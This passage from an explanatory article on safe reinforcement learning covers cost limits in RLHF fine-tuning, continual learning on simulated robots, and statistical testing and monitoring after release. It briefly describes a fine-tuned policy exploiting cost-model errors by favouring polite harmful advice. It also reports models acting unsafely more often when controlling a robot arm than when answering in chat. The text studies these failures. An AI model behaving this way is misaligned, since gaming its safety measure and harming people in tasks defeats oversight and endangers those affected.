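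Designers can look for such gaps by comparing the measured cost with data that training did not use, such as accident reports or people's ratings of recorded runs. They can then add the missing harm to the cost function. But the current policy may be infeasible under the new cost, so the chain of feasible policies has to start again, possibly with recovery steps.

### Fine-tuning language models under a cost limit

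Constrained fine-tuning of language models relies on learned costs and builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. In Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024), people compare replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons are used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons a cost model. A primal-dual method then trains the language model to earn high reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit.

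The trust-region theory could also apply to such fine-tuning, and part of it becomes simpler if each prompt gets one reply and the whole reply is treated as a single action. The prompts do not depend on the language model, so the new policy faces the same states as the old one. The surrogate therefore has no state error, and CPO's allowance is zero because γ is zero. With exact data, every update keeps the language model feasible for that cost model and those prompts.

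This is hard to use with sampled replies, because the weight on each old reply is again a product of probability ratios, one for each token (piece of text). If each of 200 tokens in a reply becomes 5 per cent more likely, the reply's weight is about 17,000, so a few replies can dominate the estimate.

Methods like PPO avoid such products by treating each token as an action. But the earlier tokens are then part of the state, so changing them changes which states come later, and the surrogate's state error returns. The same happens in a conversation, where the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. The KL penalty common in RLHF does not directly control this error, because it measures distance from the original model rather than the current one.

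C3PO is based on PPO, which Milosevic and colleagues describe as the method of choice in many RLHF pipelines. However, C3PO's results on simulated robots are weak evidence about language models.

None of the trust-region results limits the cost model's errors. Suppose the cost model assigns a high cost to rude harmful advice but a low cost to polite harmful advice. Fine-tuning can make the rude advice rare while the polite advice becomes more common, because people rate it as helpful. The measured cost falls, and the policy is feasible as measured by the cost model.

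Using the language model for a different kind of task creates a further gap. Alt compared six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a hazard in the scene. The models acted unsafely in 14 per cent of episodes when they answered in chat and in 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot arm, although information revealing the hazard was available in both settings. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent. The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase.

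Alt did not test whether a cost limit in training prevents this, but the results show that a low rate of harm in chat can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour as a robot controller. A cost limit on chat replies has the same weakness, because controlling a robot puts the model in states that the fine-tuning did not cover. Even changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, produces a different policy. If a model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.6 and a harmless one otherwise, halving the temperature for that choice raises the probability of the harmful reply to 0.69.

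### Learning after release

If training continues after deployment, the exact update keeps every policy feasible, even with a new reward, as long as the environment and the cost function stay the same.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of practical methods on simulated robots in changing environments. A half-cheetah and an ant lost and regained legs at intervals of a million time steps, under unchanged speed limits. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button or shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug.

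CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, and rose again the second time it switched to the button. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes, but the objects and required movements also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward.

The experiments also included Safe EWC, a method that subtracts five times the cost from the reward and discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The table shows the final reward, or the success rate for the arm, followed by the average total cost per task.

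| Robot | PPO, no cost limit | CPO | Safe EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2,079 / 7,368 | 1,536 / 496 | 1,631 / 393 |
| Ant | 3,282 / 9,181 | 2,709 / 886 | 2,690 / 312 |
| Arm | 89% / 112,210 | 85% / 68,818 | 14% / 25,014 |

CPO had much lower costs than PPO on the first two robots, so a cost limit still helps in a changing environment. Safe EWC had even lower costs than CPO, but it rarely completed the task on the arm. The arm's costs varied so much across the five training runs that the averages are unreliable. These are total costs, not amounts over the limit, so they do not show how many policies were infeasible.

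A safety margin can cover one change in the environment, but it is harder to maintain through repeated changes. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the environment may shift by ε = 0.001 between updates. With γ = 0.99, a policy with a cost return of 15.1 stays feasible after one shift, because the cost return can rise by at most 9.9. But the cost return may then be 25, and the next update has to bring it back to 15.1 before another shift. The learner stays feasible only if its updates can lower the cost return as fast as the shifts raise it.

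### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Testing the policy to be deployed, in its deployment environment, covers changes in the starting states, the environment and the policy's randomness together. It needs less data than certifying a whole training run because only one policy has to be checked. If each episode costs between 0 and 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99 per cent confidence that the average over about 920 episodes underestimates the expected cost by no more than 5. A measured average of 20 would then be enough to accept the policy under a limit of 25.

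Those episodes can do real harm if the policy is infeasible, so the first ones need supervision. The operator also has to repeat the test after each update or change of task, and the result still depends on the cost function.

Monitoring can detect changes that happen after the test. Suppose the average cost per episode is 20, with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator raises an alarm when the average over a batch of 100 episodes exceeds 25. If the true average stays at 20, about one batch in 160 gives a false alarm. If the true average rises to 30, the next full batch will almost certainly trigger the alarm, but by then 100 episodes have run under an infeasible policy. The delay may be much longer for rare disasters.

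Coursey and colleagues signalled each task change to their algorithms and leave open the effect of imperfect detection. Gradual changes, such as a wheel wearing down, are harder to detect than sudden ones, such as a missing leg.

After an alarm, the system needs something safe to do. A warehouse robot can usually park while engineers investigate, but a car on a motorway needs a fallback policy that is also feasible in the changed conditions.
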